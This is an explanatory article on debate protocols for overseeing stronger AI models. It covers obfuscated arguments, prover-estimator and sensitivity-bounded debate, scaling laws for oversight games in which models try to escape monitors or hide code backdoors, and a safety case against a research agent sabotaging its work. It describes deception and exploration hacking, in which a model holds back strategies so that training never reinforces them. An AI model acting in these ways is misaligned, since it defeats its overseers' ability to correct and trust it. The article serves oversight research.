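For example, a computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding its factors, and for some numbers of that length nobody knows a feasible way to find them. Suppose Alice claims that one of these numbers is prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims separately that each one contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If he picks a range at random, Alice splits it into 1,000 more, and he picks again, the chance that his final range contains a factor could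 be as low as one in a million.

The original theory of debate didn't face this problem, because with unlimited computing power Bob would find the factor. The judge can't take Bob's word that there must be a flaw somewhere, because he could say that about a correct argument too. If the number really were prime, the judge would see the same 1,000 plausible claims and hear the same objection. In this example, the judge could also run the quick test, but most questions don't have one.

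Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in the earlier experiments. They think training could produce such arguments in some settings, since a dishonest debater gains from an argument that is easy to make and hard to refute.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol in which the honest debater needs only polynomial work, avoids the problem by making Alice write out her complete argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob points to a wrong step if there is one, and the judge may need only a single human judgement to decide. In the primality example, Alice would have to show her work for every range, which is no easier than finding the factor, so she could not finish her false argument.

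The protocol assumes that a complete argument exists and is short enough to write. Splitting each claim into 99 smaller ones produces 970,299 claims at the third level and about 9.5 billion at the fifth. For the software change, the coding model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works and answer every plausible objection in advance. This saves the person's time but loses the main advantage of debate, which is that the debaters can go straight to the part they disagree about.

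### Making Alice find the mistake

Prover-estimator debate, published in 2025, lets Alice split up her claim again but changes what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the false claim:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and supports her answer with smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice picks one of the probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
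4. The debate continues on that claim in the same way, until it reaches a question simple enough for a person.

If neither side can locate a flaw, Bob now wins. In the primality example, he can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Those probabilities are consistent with one range in 1,000 containing a factor, so they do not support Alice's conclusion. To defend it, she would have to show that his estimate for a particular range is wrong. She can't, because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

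If the number really were prime, however, Alice would lose with the same argument. Her conclusion depends on all 1,000 claims being true, and lowering each probability by a tenth of a percentage point would undermine it. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, whose conclusions do not change when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. When Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even if she is right, which makes the protocol less useful but does not cause it to accept false answers.

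Alice has to find a stable way to split the question and be able to answer the parts. Bob needs somewhat more computation than Alice, because his strategy comes from repeatedly playing Alice against herself. His strategy therefore depends on hers, and the guarantee applies only once hers is fixed. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Alice might still give false answers to a few of them without being caught.

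An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the probability of one claim given others. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the probability of each claim taken alone.

### Arguments with room for error

In October 2026 some of the same researchers published a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Their example is a model that does social science research and defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most published papers support it. Say there are 99 papers, so at least 50 must support the assumption. Alice states which papers support it, and Bob picks one of them to check.

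If most of the papers don't support the assumption but Alice says that 66 do, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66. Bob then has about a 26% chance of finding an error by checking one at random. If she claims only 50, one error is enough to reverse the conclusion, and his chance falls to 2%. Bob can therefore object that her argument is too sensitive to errors. If its sensitivity exceeds a limit that the developers set in advance, she loses at once.

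The researchers measure this sensitivity with a number $\rho$, called fractional block sensitivity. Bob assigns each of Alice's answers a weight $t_i$ of zero or more, so that every set $B$ of errors that would reverse her conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight that achieves this is

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every such } B$$

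He then picks answer $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors form one of these sets, so he picks an error with probability at least $1/\rho$. For the 66 papers, each weight is 1/17 and $\rho$ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

Alice then defends the answer Bob picked by splitting it up in the same way. After $d$ levels, a person judges the single claim that remains. If Alice's original answer was false, she loses with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, so the debate has to run about $\rho^d$ times to catch her. The table shows, for three levels, how much this depends on the form of the argument.

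| Alice's claim at each level | Errors that would reverse it | Sensitivity $\rho$ | $\rho^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 answers are yes, and a majority is enough | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 50 of 99 answers are yes, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 answers are yes, and all of them have to be | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

Bob only has to solve the equation for the weights. He does not need to know which answers are false, so hiding the flaw from him no longer helps Alice. She still has to be able to answer every smaller question along the path he picks. Unlike the 2025 protocol, this one gives Bob a method that works whatever Alice does, and the guarantee holds for each individual question. An honest Alice can always win by telling the truth if she has an argument below the limit.

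Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better as long as human judgement remains a black box. If the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different, any method needs a number of human judgements proportional to $\rho^d$ to find a flawed claim reliably. The logarithmic result from February doesn't contradict this, because there an all-powerful debater shows the judge where the error is. When neither debater knows where it is, the judge has to use human judgements to search for it.

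### How restrictive is this condition?

Chen and colleagues at MIT arrived at a similar condition without using debate. They object that debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. They show that one untrusted model is enough if the result stays the same when a small share $\varepsilon$ of the human answers change. The judge can then spot-check a number of answers proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all.

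Both groups consider the restriction reasonable. People make mistakes, so nobody should trust a conclusion that one mistaken judgement would overturn. Chen and colleagues suggest building in redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer, though this does little to correct mistakes that everyone shares.

But many safety claims are of the most sensitive kind. The payroll program is secure only if none of its 5,000 lines lets an employee change a colleague's bank details, so a single bad line makes the claim false. Asking three people about each line makes the answers more reliable but doesn't change that. Alice would need a different argument, with overlapping evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest providing so many tests that together they make a fault unlikely, even if Bob doubts each one. Tests work well for faults that cause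 wrong payments, but less well when an attacker has hidden a fault so that no ordinary input triggers it. A stable argument may therefore be hard to find for questions about deliberate sabotage.

### When the person makes a mistake

In all these protocols, the person's answers define what is correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) instead considers a person who may carry out a check wrongly. The person runs a series of small checks on a single model's claim, accepting it once it has passed enough of them and rejecting it as soon as one fails or time runs out.

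In their example, an organiser checks whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If it has to meet $J$ requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least $1/J$, however persuasively the model defends it. Given a limit on how often a false claim passes a check and on how often the person makes a mistake, the researchers calculate how many passes are needed to keep the risk of accepting a false claim below a chosen level. For a true claim,

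$$\Pr(\text{accept}) \ge \prod_{t=1}^{T} a_t\, c_t$$

where $T$ is the number of checks, $a_t$ is the chance that the model gives an adequate answer in round $t$, and $c_t$ is the chance that the person then checks it correctly.

Each extra check makes a person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. Suppose each check has a 10% chance of exposing a false claim. After 29 checks, the risk of accepting it is below 5%. But if the person wrongly rejects a true claim on 1% of checks, it passes all 29 only 75% of the time. If the person also overlooks half of the faults that the checks expose, they need 59 checks to keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, and a true claim passes them all only 55% of the time.

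The October protocol has the same difficulty. In the example with 66 supporting papers and three levels, about 174 runs would catch a false answer with 95% probability. Each run ends in a human judgement, and an honest Alice has to win them all. If the person wrongly rules against her 1% of the time, she has only a 17% chance of winning all 174. The developers could let her lose a few runs, but would then need more runs to tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one.

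Smaller checks can help because people carry them out more reliably. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, five small random checks of a matrix multiplication meet both targets, while doing the whole multiplication with the same effort does not. But Zhang and colleagues assumed the figures for mental effort, and their simulations involved no people. When a second language model checked answers to two sets of difficult questions, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. The theory also needs a limit on how often false claims pass a check, which a list of requirements provides but a question such as "is this program safe?" does not.

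### How success changes with the gap in ability

The theorems give conditions under which a weak judge can succeed, but not how often real judges do. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this with four games between language models. In each game, a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to escape oversight. The researchers used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the Guard's rating in a game is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

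$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time, and one 800 points behind wins about 1%. Each model also has a general rating from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The researchers fitted lines relating general ratings to ratings in each role, then used those lines to predict how often a Guard would succeed against a Houdini whose general rating is 400 points higher.

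| Game | The Guard's task | Who gains more from general ability | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one hidden enemy among them | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots harmful behaviour hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor keeps a fictional company's AI from escaping | Guard | 9.4% |

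Debate's 51.7% success rate is almost no better than guessing, since a judge who flips a coin is right half the time. The other games have far lower success rates, but random play almost never wins them. The predicted rates generally fall further as the gap widens, though debate's levels off near 50%, where the judge learns nothing from the debaters.

These figures already include some help for the Guard, because the researchers assumed nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, as in iterated amplification. They chose the number of steps that gave the highest chance of success. Every step has to succeed, so adding steps helps only if each becomes much easier. For example, suppose ratings in a game rise point for point with general ability and the Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally able Houdini. Against a Houdini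 800 points stronger, the Guard succeeds 9% of the time in a single step. With four steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and all four succeed 33% of the time. With eight steps, all succeed only 27% of the time. If the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, a single step is usually best.

The predictions are rough. The researchers played only single steps and assumed that the steps in a chain are independent, though an early mistake could make later ones more likely. In the Backdoor Code games they played, even the strongest Houdinis hardly exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards, which is much better for the Guard than the predicted 10%. Stronger Houdinis did better there because their backdoors worked more often, not because the backdoors were harder to spot. The models are also old now, and they tried to deceive only because the researchers told them to.

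The debate game had three rounds of plain exchange, without cross-examination or any test of how sensitive an argument is. Its results are therefore a reason for caution about simple debate between unequal models, but they don't show how well the newer protocols work. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open whether real language models would come close to its theoretical figures.

### What a safety case needs besides a cheap judge

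Even a protocol that works perfectly would only tell developers which answers to reward. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues work out what developers would have to show if they relied on debate to keep an AI research agent from sabotaging its work inside an AI company. The argument depends on four claims:

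1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the agent is in use.
4. The company can tolerate that many errors.

The protocols whose judges need little time or compute support only the second claim, and only if the human judgements they rely on are reliable enough for the questions people are asked. Buhl and colleagues restrict the agent to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements, because they expect people to have fewer systematic biases on such questions. They also need a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and they had prover-estimator debate in mind.

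The first claim could fail even with a perfect judge because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. For instance, Bob might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Developers would see both debaters stop improving, just as they would if both had reached their best. One proposed test is to keep training Bob while leaving Alice unchanged. If her reward doesn't fall much, she probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking, and they expect that doing so will require new ways to examine a model's internal workings.

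The third claim requires developers to continue debate training while the agent is in use, since its work will differ from the training questions. They would correct errors only after some have occurred, so the argument applies only where the damage from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next round of training, is small compared with what is at stake. Buhl and colleagues therefore describe a restricted setting. One copy of the model gives advice but cannot run code. Another runs experiments for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection. It then sends back a report, and the developers reset the data centre.

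Isolating the agent limits what it can do directly, but people may still act on its reports. An occasional wrong report does little harm when the company is choosing how to store data, but a lot when it is deciding whether its next model is safe. Buhl and colleagues include alignment research among the agent's tasks, so developers would have to show that no decision about safety depends on a single report, or on several that share the same mistake.
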